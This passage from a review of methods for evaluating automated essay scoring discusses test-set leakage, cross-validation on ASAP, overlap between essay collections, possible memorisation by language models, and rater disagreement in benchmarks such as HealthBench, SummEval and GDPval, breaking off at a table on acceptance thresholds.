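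An examining body can run a similar test privately. *An evaluation of automated scoring of NAPLAN persuasive writing* describes a 2013 trial by ACARA, the authority that runs Australia's national tests. ACARA gave 1,356 student essays on one prompt to Measurement Incorporated, the company behind the current version of Project Essay Grade. The company received two readers' scores on ten criteria for 1,017 of the essays, and used 677 for training and 340 for validation. It then had to predict the scores of the other 339, which ACARA withheld. The company could not have trained on those scores, but 339 essays is a small test set. If the true QWK were 0.80, chance could easily produce a result of 0.77 or 0.83.

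A test set can't be used to measure agreement if its organizers withhold the scores and no longer grade submissions. This is in practice what happened to ASAP's validation and test essays. Researchers can still train on the text, for example by having a program learn from its own predictions, as Choi and colleagues did with other unscored essays.

Publishing every score allows any analysis but leaves it to researchers to keep test essays out of training. ASAP 2.0 is now released this way. Its makers created it for a competition that ended in July 2024, and The Learning Agency, the American organization that maintains the collection, offers about 24,000 essays with their scores for download on its *Datasets* page.

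### Five-fold cross-validation

In each of their five runs, Taghipour and Ng use three parts of the file (60 percent of the essays) for training, one part for choosing a version of the program, and one part for testing. Their code for making this division, published in *Neural Essay Assessor* alongside the paper, uses only the training file. Many later researchers have copied the division.

A neural network can get worse at scoring new essays if it trains for too long, so a separate part of the essays is used to choose which version to keep. Taghipour and Ng let each network go through the training essays 50 times, measured its QWK on the fourth part after each pass, and kept the version with the highest result. That result overstates how well the version scores new essays, because they chose the version for its high QWK on that part. The QWK on the fifth part doesn't have this problem.

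Cross-validation has an advantage over an official test set because it tests on every scored essay. That gives 723 to 1,805 test essays per prompt, compared with 304 to 601 in the vendor study. The gain is largest on prompt 8, where a QWK of 0.70 would typically be off by chance by about 0.04 with the roughly 145 essays in a single test fold, and by about 0.02 with all 723.

One drawback is that the five runs produce five different programs. Their average QWK describes the training method, and a school using that method would probably train a sixth program on all the scored essays. The sixth might be slightly better, since each of the five trains on only about 7,800 essays, including about 430 for prompt 8. The difference is probably small, given how well Choi and colleagues' program did with far fewer training essays.

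Cross-validation within each prompt also does not test systems on new prompts. Publishing the official test scores would not change this, because the vendor study's test essays answered the same eight prompts as the training essays.

### Ten years of testing on the same essays

Cross-validation keeps a program from training on its test essays, but researchers can still look at the test results and change the program. Suppose a group builds twenty equally good versions. The average QWK over the eight prompts varies by about 0.004 by chance, so if the versions' errors were unrelated, the highest-scoring version would score about 0.007 too high. The actual effect is smaller because versions tested on the same essays have much of their chance error in common.

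This hardly matters when the differences in scores are large. Taghipour and Ng compared four kinds of network, and their average QWKs ranged from 0.675 to 0.746. A different sample of essays would be very unlikely to change which network scored highest.

Using test results to choose among methods or prompts matters more when gains are small. Jong, Kim and Ri (2022), in *Improving Performance of Automated Essay Scoring by using back-translation essays*, doubled the training data by translating every essay into Chinese or French and back into English. They used Taghipour and Ng's division and tried several rules for scoring the translated copies. On prompt 8, they tested eleven combinations of language and rule. Three beat the program trained without the extra data, which had a QWK of 0.705, and the best reached 0.707. They then tried the method on a second program, but only on the five prompts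 where the first program had improved on the test essays. Counting the other three prompts as unchanged, the average gain was 0.002.

A gain that small could easily be luck, because neural networks start from random settings. When Taghipour and Ng averaged the predictions of ten networks of the same kind with different starting points, QWK rose from 0.746 to 0.756, five times that gain.

Reuse of the same essays can't explain most of the progress on ASAP, though. Taghipour and Ng's best system had a QWK of 0.761, and NPCR reached 0.817 six years later. The 0.056 gain is about fourteen times the chance variation in the average. The programs got better at scoring ASAP essays, but perhaps partly by becoming more specialized. The poor results of strong ASAP designs on ICLE++ suggest this. A secret test set of essays on the same eight prompts would detect lucky choices but not specialization.

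Within a single project, researchers can avoid the problem by using fresh essays for each decision. In *RUBRICWORLD*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly edit the rubric that another model used for scoring. They reserved 1,500 scored essays for deciding whether to accept edits, and used a different group of them in each round. The groups eventually run out, however, and a research field that has shared one file since 2012 has no such reserve.

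### Comparisons with the 2012 leaderboard

Cross-validation results on ASAP can't be ranked alongside the competition's leaderboard entries, because the 2012 entrants could train on all 12,978 scored essays and the organizers tested their systems on different essays.

The method of averaging also differed. The competition used the Fisher transformation, which converts the QWK for each prompt to

z = ½ ln((1 + QWK) / (1 − QWK)),

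averages the eight values of z, and converts the average back. This gives more weight to high values. For two prompts with QWKs of 0.5 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.70 and the Fisher average is 0.77. Taghipour and Ng used the plain average, which gave 0.761 for their best system. They report that the Fisher average would have been 0.768, and call the difference slight. It is more than three times the gain that Jong and colleagues reported.

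EASE, an open-source system, appears in both sets of results. It came third among 154 teams in the competition, and its best QWK on the five-part division was 0.705. Taghipour and Ng's system scored higher on that division, so it would probably have beaten EASE in 2012 as well. But the comparison can't show whether their system would have won, because it leaves out the top two entries.

Even researchers who use the same five parts don't always measure the same thing. Uto combined the predictions from all five runs and calculated one QWK per prompt, while others calculate a QWK for each run and average the results. With parts divided at random, the two methods should give nearly the same result. Jin and colleagues trained one model on all eight prompts instead of one model per prompt, and found that this lowered QWK by no more than 0.005. The choice of reference score can matter far more,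 as the choice between sums and averages did on prompt 1.

### Different divisions of the newer collections

ASAP 2.0 has official training and test parts with public scores, but not all papers use them. Kucia and colleagues report 17,307 training essays and 7,421 test essays, 24,728 in total. Pu and colleagues report 14,711 training essays and 2,596 test essays. These add up to 17,307, the size of the official training part, and the test essays are 15 percent of it, so they almost certainly come from that part. Rangel and Davalos used a third test set, their sample of 1,000 essays.

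A language model that has not trained on any of these essays should do about equally well on each test set, provided the scores are distributed similarly. Yet two papers that a table would list together under "ASAP 2.0" report very different results for Llama 3.1 8B. Kucia and colleagues report QWKs of 0.37 and 0.46, depending on the instructions, while Pu and colleagues report 0.06 for a compressed version of the model with their original rubric. The gap must come from the instructions, the compression or the way the researchers extracted scores from the model's answers. It is too large to come from the choice of test essays, because chance would move the result on 2,596 essays by only about 0.02.

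The division matters more for programs that train on the essays. ELLIPSE has 3,911 official training essays and 2,571 official test essays, but these were merged and divided again for MTAA. If 80 percent of the merged essays went into training, so did about 80 percent of the official test essays. Anyone who downloaded the finished program and ran it on the official test set would then mostly be testing it on essays it had already seen.

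Kucia and colleagues list 6,508 "train" and 1,979 "test" essays for DREsS, using these labels for consistency with the other datasets. The "train" essays are the older ones that Yoo and colleagues gathered from other collections, and the "test" essays are the new ones by Korean students. The labels did no harm in Kucia and colleagues' experiment, because they tested models without training them and used both parts, but another researcher could mistake the labels for an official split.

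### The same essays in two collections

A program can also train on its test essays by using another collection that contains them. Pu and colleagues say that the ASAP 2.0 essays come from PERSUADE 2.0, the collection introduced in *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* (2024). Many of the essays may be in both collections, but not all of them can be. ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 essays on seven prompts, and PERSUADE has 25,996 on fifteen. If PERSUADE contained every ASAP 2.0 essay, its other eight prompts would have only 1,268 essays between them.

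The overlap is easy to miss because the two collections appear under different names and in different papers. *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) presents ASAP 2.0 as an improvement on the original ASAP, with information about the students, consistent rubrics and the source texts. PERSUADE is also a popular source of training data, and according to The Learning Agency's *Competition Data*, it supplied the training essays for a competition on identifying and rating the parts of an argument. A researcher could adapt a program from such a competition for scoring and test it on ASAP 2.0 without realizing that it had been trained on some of the essays.

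Training on test essays could raise QWK substantially. Suppose a program's QWK is 0.75 on essays outside its training data, so its total penalty is a quarter of the chance penalty. If it trained on 30 percent of the test essays and reproduces their scores exactly, its penalty falls by 30 percent, to 0.175 of the chance penalty. Its QWK rises to about 0.83, though it is no better at scoring new essays.

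DREsS overlaps with the original ASAP in the same way, because its older essays include nearly all the ASAP essays on prompts 1, 2, 7 and 8. If a researcher trained a program on DREsS and then tested it on the usual five-fold ASAP splits, nearly all the test essays on those four prompts would already have been in the training data.

Checking for duplicates takes little work. Pu and colleagues gave each answer a code calculated from the question and the text, and their software would not run if the same code appeared in two parts of the data. The check found duplicates in another of their datasets, a private set of short answers written by teachers. But changing one character produces a completely different code, so the check would miss, for example, copies of an essay in two collections whose makers had removed students' names in different ways. Measuring how many phrases two essays share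 would find such copies.

### Language models that may have seen the scores

Taghipour and Ng's networks had no pretraining beyond a standard set of word vectors, so they could learn scores only from the essays they trained on. Jin and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-9B, a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. If that text included a copy of the ASAP training file, the model had been trained on every test essay and its score before the experiment began. Dividing the essays into five parts doesn't prevent this, because it controls only the researchers' own training.

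Public copies are easy to find. ASAP has been online since 2012, and the license for ASAP 2.0 lets anyone redistribute it. Researchers may also expose essays by sending them to a commercial model for scoring, if the company keeps the data for training. For this reason, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *CUP&A Public Research Dataset Releases* asks users of its collection of learners' essays to run language models on their own computers, or to use commercial ones only if the provider does not retain the data for training.

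The available evidence is indirect, but it suggests that models don't simply recall essay scores. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, using the original rubric, gave the right score to 18 percent of the ASAP 2.0 test essays. Giving every essay a 3 would have been right for 37 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max also agreed poorly with the original ASAP scores, which had been public for much longer. A model that recalled the scores and used them when grading would have done far better.

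These results don't rule out weaker effects. A model might remember which scores are common on a prompt, or recall scores only in response to certain instructions. High results, such as Claude Fable 5.1's close agreement with the human scores on ASAP 2.0, are harder to interpret because they could reflect good judgment, exposure to the scores, or both.

One direct test would be to give a model the first half of an ASAP essay and ask it to continue. The essays contain many unusual misspellings and placeholders such as "@CAPS1", so a model that reproduced the second half word for word would almost certainly have memorized it. This would show that the essay's text was in the training data, but not that its score was.

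The unscored essays from 2012 would allow a better test, because they answer the same prompts as the public ones and their scores have never been published. If the organizers still have the scores, they could compare a model's QWK on these essays with its QWK on the training file. With about 4,300 unscored essays, chance would rarely produce a gap of 0.02 in average QWK, so a model that did that much better on the public essays would probably be drawing on scores it had seen.

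## Other evaluation datasets with the same gaps

Essay scoring shares its problems with other fields in which people judge work that has no single right answer. Tests of language models on medical advice, news summaries, office work and computer code also depend on raters who disagree, a limited range of tasks, and answers that must be kept secret. Some of these datasets contain evidence that ASAP lacks, such as a hundred judgments of the same item.

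### Disputed items behind a good average

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalyzed three datasets that software researchers use to test language-model judges, which are models that rate work in place of a person. In one, three people rated each of 1,163 short summaries of computer code. In another, six volunteers rated 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. In the third, nine computer science students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. All the scales have five points.

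He and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic much like QWK that works with any number of raters. They then sorted the items into three strata according to how well the raters agreed:

- For code summaries, all three raters gave the same score (high), two of them did (partial), or all three differed (low).
- For commit messages, the highest and lowest of the six scores were equal (high), one point apart (partial), or further apart (low).
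- For readability, at least five of the nine raters gave the median score (high), three or four did (partial), or fewer did (low).

The table gives alpha for each stratum, with the stratum's share of the items in brackets. The alphas for code summaries are averages for Java and Python code.

| What the raters judged | All items | High | Partial | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summary: content | 0.75 | 1.00 (42%) | 0.54 (50%) | 0.01 (8%) |
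| Code summary: conciseness | 0.52 | 1.00 (54%) | 0.13 (42%) | −0.23 (4%) |
| Code summary: fluency | 0.50 | 1.00 (39%) | 0.27 (53%) | −0.21 (8%) |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.57 | 1.00 (9%) | 0.76 (47%) | 0.24 (45%) |
| Commit message: why it changed | 0.69 | 1.00 (21%) | 0.83 (29%) | 0.40 (50%) |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.35 (48%) | 0.12 (45%) | −0.02 (7%) |

Overall agreement on the content of code summaries was 0.75, as high as the average agreement between ASAP's raters. Yet on 8 percent of the summaries, agreement was no better than chance. Agreement on the most disputed commit messages stayed above zero, probably because raters could still tell messages that deserved a 0, 1 or 2 from those that deserved a 2, 3 or 4. But these disputed messages make up about half of the dataset.

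Part of this pattern comes from the method. If a researcher selects items because three raters gave them three different scores, agreement within that group will be poor whatever caused the differences. Some items may be hard to judge, and on others one rater may have made a mistake. Only new raters could tell these cases apart.

The same selection can make a language model look better than people. On the summaries in the low stratum, GPT-4-turbo's scores for content agreed with the median human score at 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the human raters agreed with one another at about zero. He and colleagues then treated one of the three raters as the judge and used only the other two to decide which summaries counted as disputed. The human judge's lead over the other two raters was 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, larger than GPT-4-turbo's leads of 0.26 and 0.30. The two raters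 had low agreement because He and colleagues had picked the summaries on which they disagreed, so any other judge, human or machine, would have looked good by comparison.

The commit messages and the readability ratings have enough raters for a fairer comparison, which measures how well each rater agrees with the median of the others. On how well a commit message explains the reason for a change, GPT-4 agreed with the median human score at 0.75. Two human raters agreed with each other at 0.69, but one rater agreed with the median of the other five at 0.78. On readability, the best model in the original study reached 0.28, while two raters agreed with each other at 0.23 and one rater agreed with the median of the other eight at 0.40.

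The classical model predicts these results fairly well. If one readability rating has a reliability of 0.23, the average of eight has a reliability of 0.71, and √(0.23 × 0.71) is 0.40, which matches the observed figure. For the two kinds of commit-message score, the model's predictions are slightly too high, at 0.80 against an observed 0.78 and 0.70 against 0.65. Uto's one-rater level for ASAP comes from the same reasoning, so these results give it some support.

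He and colleagues ran three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, on the same items, along with two systems in which several models or strategies vote or negotiate. Each of the five agreed with the median human score better than the original judge did on at most four of the nine comparisons.

Like ASAP, these datasets have ordered scales and a reference score that combines several ratings, and researchers have compared machines with that score and people with one another. ASAP's raters were trained to apply a rubric, whereas the software raters were mostly volunteers and students, which may be one reason why agreement on readability was so low. ASAP also has only two ratings per essay, so comparing one rater with "the rest of the panel" means comparing two individuals. Essay researchers can therefore only calculate the one-rater level, not observe it.

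He and colleagues also propose a summary score that weights each item by how closely its raters agree compared with random scoring. Ratings of 5, 5 and 5 get a high weight, and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 get none. With this weighting, the disputed half of the commit messages would count for 17 percent of the result on explaining why a change was made. The weighting makes sense for choosing between judges, but it would be doubtful for an exam because disputed essays need grades too.

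### A hundred labels for one item

To learn what disagreement means, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, creating the ChaosNLI dataset. For most items, people read a short text and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. For the rest, they choose the more likely of two explanations for an event. Earlier datasets took the majority of five labels as the right answer, or a single label for the explanations.

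Collecting 100 labels per item resolved only some of the disagreements. One text describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five people called this definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new people said the text doesn't show whether it is true, so the original answer came from an unrepresentative sample. Another text describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The 100 people split 50 to 50 on this one. More labels won't resolve that disagreement, and an answer key that marks one side wrong misrepresents what readers think.

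Nie and colleagues mostly chose items on which the original five people had split three to two. The majority answer changed on 25 percent of the items from one source dataset, 32 percent of those from the other, and 11 percent of the explanation items. Language models of the time were nearly perfect on items that people agreed about and barely better than guessing on those they disagreed about most.

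When a dataset is meant to record disagreement, agreement between labelers is no longer a way to spot careless ones. Nie and colleagues instead checked labelers with a separate set of items on which more than 95 percent of people had given the same answer. Labelers had to pass a test on five of these before starting, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and anyone who scored below 75 percent on the checks lost access to the work. An essay-scoring program could do the same with a few essays that clearly deserve a 1 or a 6.

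The comparison with essays has limits. The labels have no order, so "correct" and "incorrect" can't be averaged, whereas an essay rated 3 and 5 can reasonably get a 4. Labeling also takes less time than scoring an essay. The typical labeler spent 10 to 13 seconds on an item, while collecting 100 ratings for each of the 1,783 essays on ASAP's prompt 1 would take about 5,900 hours at two minutes an essay. Collecting that many ratings for a few dozen essays would be more realistic, and would be enough to show how often two raters' scores of 3 and 9 reflect a mistake and how often they reflect different opinions.

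### Physicians judging medical answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests chatbots' answers to health questions. Physicians marked each answer they reviewed as either meeting or not meeting a given criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one criterion applied to one answer, and nearly all cases have exactly two raters, as in ASAP.

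The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. They chose "met" 77 percent of the time, and two people giving random verdicts at that rate would disagree on only about 35 percent. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement is 1 − 0.225/0.354, or 0.36. This is the same as QWK when there are only two possible verdicts, and it is about half the average for ASAP's raters.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the verdicts by source, much as Brennan did for writing scores. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for 2.4 percent and differences between criteria for 15.8 percent. They attribute the remaining 81.8 percent to disagreement that depends on the case. This figure is too high, because their model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes differences in answer quality that both physicians noticed. By a rough correction based on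 the disagreement rate, disagreement between physicians on the same case makes up about 60 percent of the variance, and differences between answers on which they agree make up a little over 20 percent.

The most useful finding for essay scoring concerns why the physician raters disagreed. Other physicians had sorted the health questions by the kind of uncertainty in them. When a question left out context or was ambiguously worded, raters disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases. When medicine had no settled answer, they disagreed on 13.4 percent, about the same as the 13.2 percent for questions with no uncertainty. Better questions would remove some of the disagreement, though these categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in it. The counterpart in essay scoring would be a rubric that gives no guidance on a common kind of response. A testing program could look for such gaps by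 checking which essays its raters disagree about.

Researchers have compared language models with HealthBench's physicians more fairly than the 2012 study compared scoring engines with people. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares an open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, with each physician's verdict, and each physician with the others who judged the same case. The model scored 0.698 and the physicians 0.672 on a scale from 0 to 1 that averages performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts. As on ASAP's prompt 2, neither side had the advantage of a combined reference score. The result suggests that the model predicts a physician's verdict slightly better than another physician does. It doesn't show that the model has better medical judgment, since a model that had learned the typical physician's opinion would do just as well.

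Raters agree much more when the criteria are factual. *MKA* (2026), a test of professional tasks, uses criteria such as whether a calculated value is within a tolerance or a required field is present, and experts were nearly unanimous in applying them. A model's scores for whole tasks correlated with the experts' at 0.966. The human comparison used a filtered selection of criteria, which may have raised agreement. An essay rubric could be rewritten in the same way, with a point for each reason given and each paragraph. Raters would agree more, but the score would be a weaker measure of whether the argument is persuasive.

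### News summaries from obsolete programs

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,600 summaries, written by 16 programs from the same 100 news articles. Experts and crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Every article came from CNN or the Daily Mail, so, as with ASAP, the rated texts are numerous but cover a narrow range.

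SummEval's ratings also show how much the choice of raters matters. One summary, about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, contains the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it an average of 1.7 for fluency but 5.0 for consistency, because the facts were right. The crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2, which looks like the halo effect, where a general impression influences each separate score. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reports that SummEval's experts agreed with one another considerably better than its crowd workers did.

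Fabbri and colleagues used the ratings to test whether automatic measures of summary quality ranked the programs as the experts did. Summary length, which ignores content, had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the experts' consistency scores, while BLEU, a standard measure from machine translation, had 0.07. With so few programs, a measure unrelated to the experts' scores would typically have a correlation about 0.18 above or below zero by chance, so small differences between measures are not meaningful. Still, word count did better than several carefully designed measures, just as it does surprisingly well on ASAP.

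Programs from 2017 to 2019 wrote the summaries in SummEval, and they made different mistakes from current models. Ratings of those summaries therefore give little evidence about how well a judge can rank summaries written today. ASAP mostly avoids this problem because students' writing changes more slowly.

Newer work covers more kinds of text. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) presents a test in two languages with six kinds of source, including medical literature, meetings and interviews. Its annotators check individual sentences and key facts instead of scoring each summary from 1 to 5. In *References Matter* (2025), three master's students used SummEval's four criteria to rate human and language-model summaries of 48 documents in a range of genres. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and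 three other models with human summaries on five datasets. The models' ranking differed between datasets, which a test on news articles alone would not have shown.

Researchers still use SummEval. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six language models score 700 SummEval summaries and 600 Korean essays on six topics, both on scales from 1 to 5. The models' rank correlation with human scores averaged 0.46 for the summaries and 0.50 for the essays. Telling a model to be strict lowered the average essay score from 3.35 to 2.73 but left the rank correlation at 0.50. Summary scores also dropped, and their ranking barely changed. Letting a strict and a lenient judge negotiate a score reduced agreement with people on both tasks.

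So models behave much alike on the two tasks, even though a rater can check a summary against the article, and part of its score has a factual answer. Raters can't check most essays this way. The closest equivalent in ASAP is the four source-based prompts, which Perelman says test reading.

### Choosing tasks from a list of occupations

The states that supplied ASAP's essays determined its eight prompts. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of whether language models can do professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) instead defined what they wanted to represent before collecting any tasks. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US economic output, then looked within each for the occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. They counted an occupation as digital if a language model classified at least 60 percent of its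 tasks, weighted by importance, as digital.

The dataset covers 44 occupations. For each one, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote at least 30 tasks based on work they had done, for a total of 1,320. OpenAI published 220 of these tasks, five per occupation.

The designers can state what the published tasks leave out because they started from a list. The US government's occupational database lists 35 skills, 41 kinds of work activity and 1,470 tasks for these occupations. The 220 published tasks involve 71 percent of the skills, 63 percent of the activities and 14 percent of the tasks. Nobody can calculate such figures for ASAP, because there is no agreed list of the writing tasks students should be able to do. A state's curriculum could serve as one.

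The design also deliberately excludes physical work, proprietary software and communication between people. The tasks come with complete instructions, and expert graders called 89 percent of the tasks well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. The difference between the full and shortened instructions resembles that between a timed essay on a set question and a paper for which the student has to find the topic and sources.

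Five tasks are very few for an occupation. If a model does as well as the expert on half of an occupation's tasks, its result on five of them could by chance be 20 points too high or too low. ASAP, by contrast, has hundreds of essays per prompt but only eight prompts. Other datasets have begun to widen the coverage. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks and 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, such as bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers.

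Even within an occupation, results depend on the kind of task. *ORQA* (2026) tests professional knowledge with questions that have definite answers, and shares nine occupations with GDPval. The two benchmarks broadly agree about which occupations are easy for models, with clear exceptions. Models correctly answered 83 percent of the questions for nurse practitioners, an occupation in GDPval's lowest group, but only 42 percent of those for lawyers, who are in its highest group. Win rates and percentages of correct answers aren't directly comparable, but the reversal is large. Legal work includes both identifying the right provision and drafting long documents, just as writing includes both letters and stories.

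### GDPval's automated grader

GDPval uses expert comparisons instead of rubric scores. Experts see a professional's work and a model's without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement between graders by coding a preference for the model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional's as 0. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two graders' codes, averaged over all comparisons. It was 65.7 percent between the automated grader and an expert, and 70.8 percent between two experts.

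Both figures measure agreement with individual experts, so they are comparable in that respect, but neither is corrected for chance. A grader who flipped a coin, or who called everything a tie, would reach about 50 percent or more. Against a 50 percent baseline, the experts were 21 points above chance and the grader 16, so the grader's agreement above chance was about three-quarters of the experts'. The relative gap is wider if experts usually prefer the same side, because chance agreement is then higher. Patwardhan and colleagues say that standard statistics such as Cohen's kappa apply less directly to ordered scores, but weighted kappa, which includes QWK, is designed for such scores.

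They also found that the grader agreed with experts less when it judged strong OpenAI models, and they link this to evidence that models tend to favor their own output. Essay scoring doesn't have this problem when students write their own essays, but it would if they used the scoring model to write them.

### Checking a benchmark against a stated use

Most people who use a benchmark did not design it, and they may not be able to tell from its description whether it covers what they need. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool to help them check. The user describes an intended use in ordinary words, and a language model writes a few sample test items for it. The program then finds the closest matches among about 70,000 items from more than twenty benchmark collections, and another model removes those that are obviously irrelevant.

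The results show uneven coverage. Of the items the tool returned for writing a function, 87 percent were relevant for Python but only 10 percent for Go. For writing stories, 76 percent were relevant for fantasy and 52 percent for historical fiction. A high score on "programming" or "creative writing" may therefore be weak evidence of ability in some common kinds of either.

Diddee and colleagues also found that two sets of items on the same subject often rank models differently. The top models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism dropped almost to the bottom on items about the same religion that asked them to complete a passage.

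The tool relies on relevance judgments, and people disagree about those too. Ten language-technology practitioners made 4,260 of them, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.10 to 0.29, mostly because they differed on whether an item was fully or partly relevant. On one group of uses, the language model's average relevance rating was 0.88, while the practitioners' average was 0.58.

For essay scoring, the idea is more useful than the tool, because a school can read ASAP's eight prompts in a few minutes and see that none asks for a lab report. Even when the topic matches, an essay benchmark suits a school only if its students, rubric and raters resemble the school's, and a search by subject can't show that.

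### Answers held on a server

GLUE, a set of nine language tasks released in 2018, is the best-known benchmark with withheld answers from before the era of chatbots. Researchers published the test questions and kept the answers on a server, which graded submitted predictions and limited how often a team could submit. ASAP had the same arrangement during its competition, but GLUE's server kept grading, so later programs faced the same test. In 2019 the best of them passed the estimated human level, and a harder successor replaced GLUE.

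Hidden test labels can be wrong. MNLI, one of GLUE's nine tasks, uses the majority of five labels as the right answer, and the ChaosNLI relabeling changed that majority on at least 5 percent of MNLI's development items. If the test items are similar, a program that always gave the most common human answer would lose about five points. Outsiders can't find out which test items are affected because they don't have the labels.

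Some current benchmarks withhold the questions as well. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), the APEX benchmark uses experts' rubrics to grade models on 400 held-out cases, 100 each from investment banking, management consulting, law and primary care. Keeping the cases private stops anyone from training on the texts, which ASAP's release of essays without scores did not. But outsiders also can't check whether the cases cover a particular use, as BenchBrowser does for public items.

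OpenAI kept most of GDPval's tasks private, published the instructions and reference files for 220, and offered its automated grader as a public service. GLUE also scored submissions on a server, but it compared each prediction with a fixed answer. GDPval's grader uses a model to judge the work, so the same work could get a different result if OpenAI replaced that model. On HealthBench, *MeditronFO* found Gemma-4-31B stricter than OpenAI's grader on the 34 criteria shared between conversations and more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation. No single correction could make the two sets of scores comparable, so the paper doesn't compare its results with published ones.

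HealthBench's makers, by contrast, published the physicians' individual verdicts, so others could reanalyze the disagreement and check the official grader. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test of GPT-4.1 as a grader on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707, compared with the 0.709 that OpenAI had reported. The risk of publishing the verdicts is that a model may have seen them in training. ASAP's organizers took the same risk with the training file, but the validation and test essays have neither published scores nor a working server to score predictions.

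The agreement figures in the table below use different statistics, so they are not comparable between rows.

| Dataset | Raters who disagree | Narrow inputs | Withheld answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | Two trained raters per essay, average QWK 0.754 | Eight prompts, US grades 7–10 | Validation and test scores unpublished, and no grading since the competition |
| Code summaries, commit messages, readability | Three to nine raters; alpha 0.23–0.75 overall, −0.23 to 0.40 on the most disputed items | One kind of software text each | None; ratings public |
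| ChaosNLI | 100 labels per item, all kept | Short English texts, mostly chosen because people had disagreed | None; labels public |
| HealthBench | Physicians split on 22.5% of cases | Health conversations; 34 shared criteria in the graded set | None for the graded set; verdicts public |
| SummEval | Experts and crowd workers, with better agreement among experts | 100 news articles, programs from 2017–2019 | None; ratings public |
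| GDPval | Two experts agree at 70.8%, uncorrected for chance | 44 US occupations, digital work only | 220 of 1,320 tasks public, with an automated grading service |
| GLUE | Majority of five labels on MNLI | Nine tasks on short English texts | Test answers on a grading server |
| APEX | Experts' rubrics | Four professions | All 400 cases held out |

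## From benchmark agreement to scoring in real examinations

A state that wants software to score its writing test has to decide how much agreement with human raters is enough. It also needs to know which students' essays the program scores inaccurately, what will happen to essays it can't score, and how anyone would notice a mistake after the results go out. A QWK on ASAP helps with the first question but hardly at all with the others.

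*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) lists five kinds of evidence that should support the use of a scoring program. Besides agreement with human scores, the testing body should show that the program suits the purpose of the test, that its scores relate sensibly to independent measures, that they stay consistent across tasks and test forms, and that the consequences of using it are acceptable for the whole population and for subgroups. ASAP can't show how scores relate to independent measures, because it includes no such measure of its students' writing.

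### The usual acceptance rules

Testing organizations have taken three numerical rules from this framework, according to Casabianca and colleagues:

- The QWK or correlation between program and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- The program's QWK should be less than 0.10 below human–human agreement.
- The program's mean score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human mean.

Testing bodies also check the mean difference for subgroups of students. Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for programs that complement rather than replace human scoring in high-stakes tests.

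The argument for 0.70 is that squaring it gives 0.49, so the program accounts for about half of the variance in the human scores and error accounts for the rest. This reasoning applies to a correlation but not to a QWK, because a constant bias in the program's scores lowers QWK without changing the correlation.

The half of the variance that the program doesn't explain also includes the raters' noise. If the reference scores have a reliability of 0.82, a correlation of 0.70 means the program explains 0.49/0.82, or 60 percent, of the variance in true scores. The same correlation with the noisier ELLIPSE ratings would mean it explains about 74 percent. The rule is therefore hardest to satisfy where the raters are least reliable.

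The argument doesn't show that half is enough for a given decision. If scores follow a normal curve and the pass mark is at the average, a program that correlates at 0.70 with the reference scores would put about 25 percent of students on the wrong side of the mark. At 0.80 it would be about 20 percent, and at 0.90 about 14 percent. Two human raters who correlate at 0.75 would also disagree on whether about 23 percent of students should pass, so 0.70 seems reasonable mainly by comparison with one human reading.

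The rule about human–human agreement has a weakness that Loukina and colleagues found in their simulation, where the comparison made programs with poor raters look better than they were.

### How high PRMSE should be

PRMSE estimates how well a program predicts true scores, so it avoids much of this trouble, but it had no accepted minimum. Casabianca and colleagues looked for one by making a good program's scores less accurate and checking how students' results changed. They used an English proficiency test for schoolchildren with 26 multiple-choice reading questions and six writing tasks, taken by 11,532 students. The program had a PRMSE of 0.986 on a task that asked students to describe a picture.

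They added random noise to the program's scores on that task, raised their average, or widened their spread. Each time, they recalculated the students' overall results and compared them with those based on human scores. They repeated this with shorter versions of the test, in which the picture task counted for more. There were four performance levels, and the last two columns show how many students stayed in the same one.

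| Program's scores on the task | PRMSE | QWK | Same level, full test | Same level, shortest test |
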